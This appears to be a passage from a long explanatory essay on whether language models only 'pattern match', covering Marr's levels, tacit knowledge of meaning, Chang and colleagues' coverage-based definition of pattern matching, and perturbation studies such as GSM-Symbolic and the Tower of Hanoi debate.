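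In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies these levels to language models. The problem is to predict the next token, and the implementation is a transformer (the standard design of stacked attention and neuron layers) running on parallel hardware. Engineers know both well, but they mostly don't know the algorithm. Kelly compares explaining a model by its training goal to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved this valley and not another.

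The training goal is not quite the same as Marr's computational level, though. The two coincide for a cash register, because an engineer built it to add and it adds, but a trained network may learn to solve a different problem from the one its developers intended. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recalls an image classifier that was trained to recognise horses and labelled pictures of them correctly. Every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark, and the network had learned to detect the watermark.

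It is also debatable whether "pattern matching" describes a model's task or its algorithm. Kelly treats the phrase as a fairly accurate name for the task, from which we can infer almost nothing about the algorithm. This fits the broadest sense of the phrase, but a critic who says a language model uses templates, n-gram counts or stored answers is making a claim about its algorithm. Kelly sometimes uses the phrase this way too. Researchers have found a direction in models' activations that separates true statements from false ones across several subjects, and Kelly argues that pattern matching, understood as association between surface features, would not produce that direction. If the phrase named only the task, no discovery about a model's insides could count against it. The task also doesn't require pattern matching in any narrow sense, since a program could predict the next token in a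 tide table by calculating the tides from the positions of the Moon and Sun.

### What makes something a mechanism

The most influential definition of a mechanism in the philosophy of biology comes from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000), and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies it to neural networks. On this definition, an account of a mechanism should describe its entities (parts with properties such as location and structure) and its activities (the changes those parts bring about). It should also describe how these are organised to lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions and so produce the behaviour being explained.

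For the Dallas prompt, the set-up conditions are the prompt and the fixed weights, and the termination condition is a probability for every possible next token. The entities include vectors, attention heads and groups of neurons. The activities include copying information from one position to another and making a token more probable. The organisation matters because information about the state has to be present at the city's position before attention can carry it forward. Describing the process as "matrix multiplication" doesn't identify the role of any part, because matrix multiplication happens throughout the network, including in parts that have nothing to do with Texas.

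Such an account can stop above the level of transistors. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and as Rabiza notes, explanations usually stop at components that a field regards as unproblematic. But the account must identify causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which can capture a regularity without capturing what produces it. A graph of Gemma's accuracy against each city's population would be descriptive, even if it predicted the model's errors perfectly.

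Deciding which parts to include in a mechanism is also difficult. Cutting off a computer's power changes its answer about Dallas, but the power supply isn't part of how the model finds capitals. Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing what the whole system is doing also changes the part. The power supply fails the second condition, because it delivers the same voltage whether the question is about Dallas or Oakland.

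In Gemma, the component for the state at the city's position passes both halves. It changes with the question, and when Zahedi and colleagues swapped it, the capital usually changed to match. The component for the state at the last position also changes with the question, but it fails the first half because swapping it rarely produced the other state's capital.

### From the training goal to "it can't reason"

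Many people who call a model a next-token predictor mean to conclude that it lacks some ability. Spelled out, the argument goes like this.

1. Developers pretrained the model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all that it does.
3. A system that only predicts tokens cannot reason.
4. So the model cannot reason.

Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, and they find two mistakes in the step from 1 to 2. The first is to ignore the later training that optimises a model for other things. The second is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Only the second objection applies to a base model, which has had no later training. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that their eyes only help them to reproduce and cannot see.

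The third premise needs its own defence, and it gains plausibility from an ambiguity in the phrase "only predicts tokens". If the phrase means that the model's output is always a set of probabilities for the next token, premise 2 is true by design. But premise 3 is then doubtful, because a mathematician who could communicate only by giving odds on the next word of a proof would still have to work out the proof. If the phrase means that the model uses only shallow statistics about words, premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 2 no longer follows from premise 1.

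A parallel argument, that models can't reason because they multiply matrices, would presumably also show that they can't predict tokens, which they do. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) explain why nobody is tempted to say that models are just number crunchers. They say that training adjusted the numbers for success at predicting tokens, which gave the model a function beyond crunching numbers. By the same reasoning, further training for good answers or good advice gives it functions beyond predicting tokens.

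Grzankowski and colleagues support this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because its makers saw children playing with it and developed it for play, with new colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. They think it is still just a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because they found no good evidence that the company had changed the basic product for that purpose. A chatbot is like Play-Doh, because its developers changed it to suit its new use.

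This is a reasonable argument about what a chatbot is for, but it has less bearing on how one works. Play-Doh could become a toy without much change in its chemistry. Likewise, a sceptic could agree that a chatbot's function is to answer questions and still maintain that it uses templates to do so.

Their other argument is that token prediction alone cannot explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, but only the second can help someone who wants to whisk an egg. A defender of the phrase can reasonably reply that the developers trained each model to predict particular texts, and that the texts explain the difference. But this doesn't explain how the baseball model gets from a question to the right pitcher. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that it has learned a network of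 associations among tokens that reflects the structure of sentences and paragraphs. This is only a small step towards a mechanism, because a set of templates and a full grammar would both fit the description.

Someone can call models next-token predictors without committing the fallacy. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan, who describes next-token prediction as "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. But he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction suffices for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so his description does not deny the model any ability. Arguing from the training goal to a limitation is fallacious only when the argument gives no reason why that goal could not produce the ability in question. Millière and Buckner themselves think it plausible that the goal and the data constrain what a model can learn.

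### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a small language in which two speakers could give all the same answers for different reasons. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence is one name followed by one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry. *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *aF* means that John is bald.

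Suppose two speakers know a language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The other has learned the names, the predicates and a rule for combining them, which makes 21 items. Both give the right meaning for every sentence, so a training program that scored only their answers would give them equal marks. We therefore can't tell from the training goal which speaker memorised the sentences and which uses the rule.

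Damage can distinguish the two speakers. If the first speaker loses an entry, one sentence becomes unintelligible. If the second loses the entry for John, all ten sentences about John become unintelligible, and losing the entry for baldness as well brings the total to nineteen. Learning also distinguishes them. The first speaker needs ten new entries to learn an eleventh name. The second needs only to learn whom the name stands for, and can then understand ten sentences that nobody has explained. A beginner who works like the second speaker could start from the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, nineteen in all because one is about both, and work out the other 81.

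The philosopher Martin Davies noticed that the effects of damage can mislead us about how knowledge is stored. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, retells his example of a speaker who has only the list of a hundred meanings but stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. We can picture a row for each name and a column for each predicate, with one nutrient flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences about John, exactly as if a single entry for "John" had been lost, even though the speaker never had such an entry.

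Davies's remedy was to look at how the speaker corrects a mistake. If *a* turns out to stand for Jack, a speaker with an entry for *a* corrects it once, and the meanings of ten sentences change together. In the grid, correcting one cell leaves the other nine unchanged. Revision can also distinguish systems that both have reusable parts. If the rule of combination changed so that every sentence was about the past, a speaker with one general rule would make one correction, while a speaker who had built the rule into each predicate would make ten. The blog post questions whether this settles the matter, since someone might invent a story about revision like the one about nutrients. That is possible, but the story would have to explain how new information about Jack reached all ten cells and no others, and an arrangement that did this reliably would be hard to distinguish from a shared entry.

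The same problem arises with ablation in language models. If removing a component impairs every answer about Texas, the component might contain information about Texas or supply something else that all those answers need, as the nutrient does. Replacing the information is more revealing. With California in place of Texas, Gemma gave the answer that would be right if the city were in California.

Budding uses Davies's later work to state when a language model has a reusable part of this kind. Davies defined tacit knowledge of a rule as something between behaving in accordance with the rule and having it written down to consult. He set three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must be about something. Second, when several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single causal factor must produce those outputs. Third, the inputs in those pairs must share a property that activates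 this factor. In Budding's example, a network completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If one internal factor handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, changing that factor should change all of those answers. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing how it completes one should not affect the others.

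Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the last condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations need only be close together. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the network processes them the same way, so her case depends on experiments, mainly one from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. They could, for instance, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if the paraphrases shared a factor.

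Neither result was perfect, as Budding acknowledges. She also reports that another group later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method Meng and colleagues used to locate a fact may not show where the model stores it. Paraphrases about the Eiffel Tower also nearly all contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so a factor that responded to those words would pass the test even if the model made no use of their meaning. The philosopher Crispin Wright similarly objected that Davies's proposal might show only sensitivity to the form of sentences. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model does not memorise each sentence separately than that it grasps what the sentences mean.

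Whether any of this counts as knowledge is a separate question. Evans contrasted a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The person can use the belief to protect a relative or to murder one, but the rat can only avoid the food. He thought that tacit knowledge of a language was similarly limited to speaking and understanding. The blog post concludes that it isn't knowledge at all. Budding doesn't address the question, and the answer doesn't affect the claim that one part of a network serves many sentences.

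### What the material and the training goal do explain

Some of a model's behaviour is still easier to explain without describing its mechanism, and the clearest case may be trouble with spelling. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "un", "believ" and "able" as examples of tokens. A model that reads "unbelievable" in those three pieces receives three vectors and no letters. To count the e's, it must have learned that "believ" contains two and "able" contains one. This explains why a model that can summarise a novel may miscount letters, and it implies that the model should do better if the user types the word with a space between the letters.

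Facts about a model's architecture can also show that some mechanisms are impossible. Millière and Buckner mention proofs that limit what a transformer can compute unless its design or the way it generates text changes. For example, a model might have to track a coin hidden under one of five cups through a long written list of swaps. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but each doubling of the list would add another round. The number of layers is fixed, so a single forward pass should fail on a long enough list. (Some of the proofs rest on unproved conjectures that most theorists believe.) A model can avoid this limit by writing down the coin's position after each swap. The limits hold whatever the model learned in training, but they don't show which of the remaining methods it uses.

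The training goal explains something that seems to puzzle people about next-token prediction, which is how a system that chooses one word at a time can write a coherent page. By the rules of probability,

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a document. A model that had every next-token probability right would therefore have the probability of every whole document right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to imperfect models. Suppose that some test can distinguish passages by the model from real ones, perhaps because characters in the model's stories change their names halfway down the page. The paper proves that if such a test exists, it is possible to reduce the model's next-token error. In this example, the model could do so by making the original name more probable. So the goal rewards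 consistency over long stretches, although it is defined one token at a time. How a model keeps track of the names is a question about its mechanism.

The best-known predictions from the training goal are in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. ("Autoregression" is generating text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.) They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One such task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. Kelly accepts that errors of this kind follow from the training goal and that nothing more is needed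 to explain them.

Unlike "pattern matching" in the widest sense, this hypothesis could have failed, because GPT-4 might have decoded both kinds of message equally well. But more than one mechanism would produce the result. GPT-4 might have decoded the letters unreliably and then corrected them towards a likely sentence, much as people read bad handwriting, or it might have guessed a likely sentence from a few letters. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable. So training for correct answers had reduced the errors without removing the influence of probability. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures for GPT-4 and o1 don't show how well the latest ones decode ciphers.

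### Three questions about Tampa

The hardware and the number of multiplications explain how long Gemma took to answer "Florida" to the question about Tampa. The training goal and the training text explain well enough why it produced the name of a place rather than some other kind of text. But the goal doesn't explain why it answered "Florida" rather than "Tallahassee", because "Tallahassee" was the better prediction. To explain that, we need to know whether the model found the state and then missed the second step.

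Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description is uniquely correct, and that the best one depends on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They mainly discuss how finely to divide a mechanism, but the point applies here too. A developer who only wanted the right answer about Tampa could add some sentences about Tallahassee to the training data without looking inside the model. It is harder to say whether those sentences would also help with Zurich. If the model has a shared step that leads from a place to its capital, training on Tampa might strengthen that step for other cities, but if it has a separate entry for each city, the developer will have to fix them one at a time.

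## A definition of pattern matching that can be tested

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of swapping interchangeable fragments into a definition of pattern matching. They tested it on models they had trained from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data.

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalising by swapping one part of an input for another that has always led to the same answer. Suppose a learner has seen several questions about the state that contains Dallas and the same questions about the state that contains Houston, and the answers always agreed. It could then answer a new question about Houston's state with the answer it has already seen for Dallas's.

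### Equivalence, the substitution graph and coverage

The definition applies to tasks in which every input has the same number of tokens and exactly one correct answer. Let f(x) be the answer to the input x, and let D be the set of inputs in the training data. Choose some of the positions in the input. A fragment a fills those positions and a context c fills the rest, so (a, c) is a complete input. Two fragments a and a′ are functionally k-equivalent if

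1. there are at least k contexts c for which both (a, c) and (a′, c) are in D, and
2. f(a, c) = f(a′, c) in every such context.

The number k is the amount of evidence the learner requires. At k = 1, one shared context is enough, as long as no other shared context contradicts it.

The substitution graph has a point for every possible input, whether or not it is in D. A line joins (a, c) to (a′, c) whenever a and a′ are k-equivalent, even if the learner has never seen either fragment in the context c. The k-coverage of D, written Coverₖ(D), is the set of all training inputs and all other inputs connected by a path of lines to at least one training input. It depends only on the data and k, so a researcher can calculate it before training a model.

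A two-step task, t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), has the same form as the Dallas question. In this example, f₁ finds a state and f₂ finds a fact about that state. The filled cells are the eight training items, and the cells with question marks are inputs the learner has not seen.

| x₁, x₂ | x₃ = capital | x₃ = bird | x₃ = flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, state | Austin | mockingbird | bluebonnet |
| Houston, state | Austin | mockingbird | ? |
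| Eisenhower, birth state | ? | ? | bluebonnet |
| Tampa, state | ? | mockingbird | ? |
| Oakland, state | Sacramento | ? | ? |

The learner has no information about what the words mean or that states exist. For simplicity, it can swap only the first two tokens together. "Dallas, state" and "Houston, state" share two contexts and agree in both, so they are interchangeable at k = 1 and k = 2. "Dallas, state" and "Eisenhower, birth state" share only one context, the flower, so they are interchangeable at k = 1 but not at k = 2. "Oakland, state" shares a context with "Dallas, state", but the answers differ, so the two are not interchangeable at any k.

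Tampa is a more awkward case because Florida and Texas have the same state bird. At k = 1, the learner therefore treats "Tampa, state" as interchangeable with "Dallas, state".

| Unseen input | Correct answer | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, state, flower | bluebonnet | covered | covered |
| Eisenhower, birth state, capital | Austin | covered | not covered |
| Eisenhower, birth state, bird | mockingbird | covered | not covered |
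| Tampa, state, capital | Tallahassee | covered, but the swap gives "Austin" | not covered |
| Tampa, state, flower | orange blossom | covered, but the swap gives "bluebonnet" | not covered |
| Oakland, state, bird | quail | not covered | not covered |
| Oakland, state, flower | poppy | not covered | not covered |

Coverage therefore marks where swaps supply an answer, but that answer can be wrong. A ninth training item giving Tallahassee as the capital for Tampa would break the second condition and remove the false link even at k = 1. Requiring k = 2 also removes the link, but then the learner cannot answer the questions about Eisenhower. In part of their mathematical work, Chang and colleagues exclude such coincidences by assuming that k is larger than the number of contexts in which two different intermediate states give the same answer.

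### Models trained on random tables

A model trained on ordinary text might answer these questions without swapping. Chang and colleagues therefore filled f₁ and f₂ with random answers, which left swapping as almost the only method available. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, each function has 2,500 entries and there are 125,000 possible inputs. The researchers kept 30% of each function's entries out of training, which left about 61,000 inputs, and drew N of those at random. They then trained a model with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which is small enough to train many times. Their standard version had 96 million parameters, or weights.

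They tested the models on two sets of 2,000 questions. In the first set, each question required entries of f₁ and f₂ that had all appeared in training, but not in that combination. In the second, each question required at least one entry that had not appeared in training.

With N = 5,000, all the questions in the first set were covered at k = 1, so a learner that required only one shared context could have answered them all. The real models needed more evidence. With 10,000 training items, accuracy was higher on questions that were still covered at larger values of k. The model learned to answer those questions early, while its accuracy on questions with weak evidence improved slowly, even over 50,000 passes through the data. On the second set, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing at random among 50 tokens.

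The result on the second set is weak evidence about the models. The entries were random, so no method could have worked out the missing ones, and a perfect reasoner would also have scored about 2%. The score does confirm that the answers hadn't leaked into the training data by some other route. The result on the first set is more informative, because the count of shared contexts predicted which questions would be hard for the model, whereas the usual distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution puts them all in the same class.

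Chang and colleagues also compared the model's activations for pairs (x₁, x₂) that led to the same intermediate state with those for pairs that led to different states. They measured the difference in average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. According to their conference slides, the difference is 0.28 for questions with weak evidence (k below 3), 0.43 at k = 3, 0.50 above that, and 0.00 for questions outside the coverage. Patching these activations from one run into another changed the answers, so the model was using them. But the activations did not generally resemble the vector for any word unless the model had also been trained on single steps. A lens like the one Zahedi and colleagues used could therefore miss an intermediate state that the model depends on.

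These clusters make the choice between "it matched patterns" and "it went by way of Texas" less clear than it seemed. If a model has the same internal state for "Dallas, state" and "Houston, state", and uses it to find the capital, that internal state plays the role of Texas. Chang and colleagues would still call this pattern matching if the model had learned the connection from shared contexts. So on their definition both observers of the Dallas example could be right. Reliable success outside the coverage would refute the claim that the model matches patterns, but finding an intermediate state does not.

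### How much data swapping needs

Chang and colleagues proved how many training items a learner needs if it relies on swaps alone. For a two-step task with a vocabulary of n tokens, it can answer every question of the first kind, with high probability, once

N ≳ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The result holds for large n and ignores logarithmic factors. A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. There are n² pairs (x₁, x₂) and n intermediate states, so about n pairs lead to each state, and swaps have to connect them all. Each input is in the training data with probability p = N/n³. For two pairs that lead to the same state, the probability that both appear with a given third token is p², so they share np² contexts on average. When that average is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ. Each pair has about n possible partners and needs a link to at least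 one, so n(np²)ᵏ must be about 1 or more. Solving for N gives the exponent above. The full proof relies on known theorems about when random graphs of this kind are connected.

The exponent is 2 when k = 1, 2.25 when k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. At 2.25, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the required data by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. So as the vocabulary grows, the learner needs more examples but a smaller share of all possible inputs. For k of 2 or more, the bound is tight, meaning that on some two-step tasks a learner with somewhat less data will almost certainly leave some questions uncovered.

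To compare this with real models, the researchers varied the vocabulary from 50 to 200 tokens and found the smallest training set with which a model reached 99% accuracy on unseen combinations soon after learning the training items. The size of that set grew as a power of the vocabulary size, with exponents of 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention, had an exponent of 2.00, although its training was too unstable to test vocabularies of more than 100 tokens.

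All four exponents agree with the theorem, but the test wasn't very demanding. Nobody measured k independently, so any exponent from 2 up to 2.5 would have agreed. The stability across model sizes is more striking, since the data required grew at about the same rate even for a model with over twenty times as many parameters. The exponent varied more, from 2.17 to 2.47, on a related task in which two first steps feed into a final one. The largest model had the lowest exponent on that task.

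### When one token matters twice

Swapping works badly when a token affects the answer in two ways. Suppose a railway sets fares by passenger, date and destination. The date of travel determines whether peak prices apply and, together with the passenger's date of birth, whether the passenger counts as a child. Ana in July and Ben in December may both count as children, but we can't swap one for the other, because peak prices make Ben's ticket cost more. We could only swap passengers who travel on the same date.

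Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, x₂ is an input to both f₁ and the second step, so two pairs that lead to the same intermediate state are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. With 50 tokens and random answers, a pair has about one possible partner for swapping, compared with about 50 in the ordinary two-step task.

Path ambiguity made the task correspondingly harder for the models. On the ordinary task, accuracy jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training items. With path ambiguity, the models fell short even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 items available, and neither the model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba did much better. A GPT-2 model eventually reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, so Chang and colleagues' term "structural barrier" is a little strong. But the model had not formed a single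 representation of each intermediate state. Its activations hardly clustered by state (0.01 on the measure used earlier) and clustered somewhat more by the combination of the state and x₂ (0.18).

Writing out the steps solved only part of the problem. When the researchers trained models to write the intermediate state before the answer, a three-step task needed far less data, and its exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The exponents for tasks with two, three and five steps became nearly equal, because writing down each result turns a long problem into a series of short ones. But path ambiguity remained. After writing "child", a model still needs the date to find the fare, and it still gets little evidence about which passengers it can treat alike. Accuracy improved but stayed below what the same training achieved on the ordinary task. These were small models trained to copy correct steps, so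 the result does not show how a reasoning model trained with rewards would do.

### Two ways to go beyond coverage

A learner that succeeds outside the coverage must be using something other than swaps. Chang and colleagues name two possibilities and describe their list as preliminary.

Property-based generalisation uses a fact about a whole function. One such fact is symmetry. The distance between two cities is the same in both directions, and a learner that knows this can give the distance from Oakland to Houston after seeing only the distance from Houston to Oakland. Another such fact is irrelevance. If a parcel's colour never affects its postage, a learner that knows this can price a parcel in a colour it has never seen.

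Shared-operator generalisation uses the same operation in more than one place. To find Anna's mother's mother, a learner can look up Anna's mother and then look up that woman's mother in the same way. If it has learned who everyone's mother is, it doesn't need to be shown each family's grandmothers. Chang and colleagues ruled out this method by using different random tables for the two steps.

Transformers often have trouble with questions that require combining two facts, apparently because their layers are separate. A fact the model has seen only in isolation may be available to the early layers, which carry out the first step, but not to the later layers, which carry out the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, and reports that looping addresses the weakness of the later layers but does not produce perfect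 accuracy on facts the model had never combined. It also cites earlier work in which training on written-out steps brought accuracy on such questions to nearly 100%.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) rearranged the training data of a GPT-2-like model without changing the model's design. They presented single facts in the position where the model would retrieve them during the second step. The model could then combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step question during training. Its earlier failure therefore came from how the training data presented the facts, not from a fixed limit of the architecture.

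### What the definition establishes

Unlike the wide sense of "pattern matching", this definition allows a claim about a model to be shown false. The claim that a model relies only on swaps with k = 2 is false if the model consistently answers questions correctly outside the 2-coverage of its training data. Saying that the model matched a deeper pattern would not rescue the claim, because the definition fixes which patterns count. Chang and colleagues accept this, since they attribute success outside the coverage to other mechanisms. Those mechanisms will need equally precise tests, or "shared-operator generalisation" could become a name for whatever the swaps fail to explain.

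The experiments support a more limited claim than the paper's title may suggest. They show how models behave when swapping is nearly the only method that could work, but not that models would rely on it if they had a better one. A person given the same random tables would also have to look for interchangeable fragments, and we wouldn't conclude that people can do nothing else. The growth in the data requirement also doesn't predict what commercial models will need, because their training text is full of symmetries and repeated operations that the researchers deliberately removed from the experiments.

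The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary text, which has no fixed length and often allows several good continuations. The second condition is so strict that one web page wrongly naming Houston as the capital of Texas would count as a contradiction, however many other pages were correct. The calculation also soon becomes impossible, because there are over a million ways to choose a fragment from a 20-token input and, with a vocabulary of 50,000, about 10⁹⁴ such inputs. Developers rarely publish their training data either. Researchers could relax the definition to allow near matches, but they would have to fix the tolerance before seeing the results.

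Chang and colleagues suggest that their account helps explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", and why models have trouble with rare facts and complex plans. These are plausible readings of other people's results, but nobody had calculated the coverage for those models. When a deployed model fails on an altered problem, missing coverage is one of several possible causes.

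The closest evidence about larger models comes from *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026), which examined equivalent sequences of operations instead of equivalent fragments of input. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order. A small model trained only on final answers may seem to have mastered a new sequence when it has already seen an equivalent one in training. In the paper's experiments on text operations, accuracy on new sequences rose from about zero when none had an equivalent in training to roughly 80% when all did.

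Their results also show how easily researchers can overlook an equivalence. They normally counted two sequences as equivalent if the outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, and accuracy on supposedly new functions was 4%. When they required matches on 95% of inputs, they missed many partial equivalences, and accuracy appeared to be 84%. Anyone who estimates what a commercial model's training data covers risks the same mistake on a much larger scale.

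Pruthi and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose substantially when this extra training included equivalent programs, meaning other programs that did the same jobs as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing function names with random strings didn't change this result, so the model wasn't just associating names with answers. The programs also differed in length and structure, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence was the only cause. The model improved on a few functions without seeing an equivalent program, possibly because the extra training contained similar programs under other names.

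## What models do when familiar problems are altered

Few researchers can calculate the coverage of a model's training data as Chang and colleagues did, so most take a problem that models solve, alter it, and see whether the models still solve it. To interpret the results, we need Chomsky's distinction from the 1960s between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Hardly anyone understands "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" on hearing it. With a pencil, though, most people can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat and the rat ate the malt, so they knew the grammar but ran out of memory.

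A model can also do well on a test without the competence the test is supposed to measure. This can happen when the training data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse on it. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so the models may have been trained on them.

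In other cases, a superficial feature of the question is enough to predict the answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Models that did well on a standard test usually judged that it did. In their training examples, shared words had been a good sign that one sentence followed from the other.

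### New numbers and more disks

By 2024, the best models could solve more than nine in ten of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. These changes should not matter to anyone who can do the arithmetic, but most models' accuracy varied between versions and was usually lower than on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For example, when they mentioned in a problem about picking kiwis that five of the kiwis were rather small, some models subtracted five from the total.

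Some of the variation was probably chance. A model that gets 90% of such problems right can easily score three percentage points higher or lower on a set of 100. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The kiwi mistake is more revealing because it fits a specific shortcut. Nearly every number in a school problem contributes to the answer, so a model could do well by using all of them. The models tested are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current ones make this mistake.

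Shojaee and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method works for any number of disks, so a solver who understands it needs no new idea for a taller stack.

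The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond some size each hardly ever succeeded. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they mostly had plenty of room to write more. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general methods of solving problems.

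Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the failures on the design of the experiments. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections is that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. A move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the models could produce. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures start well below the limit, and suggests that the models decided to stop early. One model had written that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long.

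Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

Occasional slips could produce a similar collapse without any change of method. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets T moves right with probability pᵀ. With p = 0.99, it would finish five disks 73% of the time and eight disks 8% of the time, and would almost never finish ten. However, a constant rate of slips does not fit all the results. At one error every 40 moves, roughly the rate the researchers saw with eight disks, a model would finish five disks less than half the time, and Claude did far better than that. Slips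 therefore seem to become more frequent with more disks, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. Random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable token, it stopped succeeding at eight disks, one disk earlier than when it chose at random.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a slip. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3, which the rules forbid. Many more invalid moves followed, and the output marked the puzzle as finished at move 63. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

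In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the length of the answers explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. The length of the answers therefore cannot be the whole problem. But the altered test was harder in one respect, because the model had to work out from the position of the disks how far the solution had got.

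Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves. Several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is weak evidence that the models understand the puzzle, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have memorised. It is better evidence that knowing a method and carrying it out step by step are separate abilities in a model. Giving models the method in the prompt did not help them, which supports the same conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues regard carrying out the steps as part of reasoning, but someone who considers it clerical work will interpret the same results as a limit on performance rather than reasoning.

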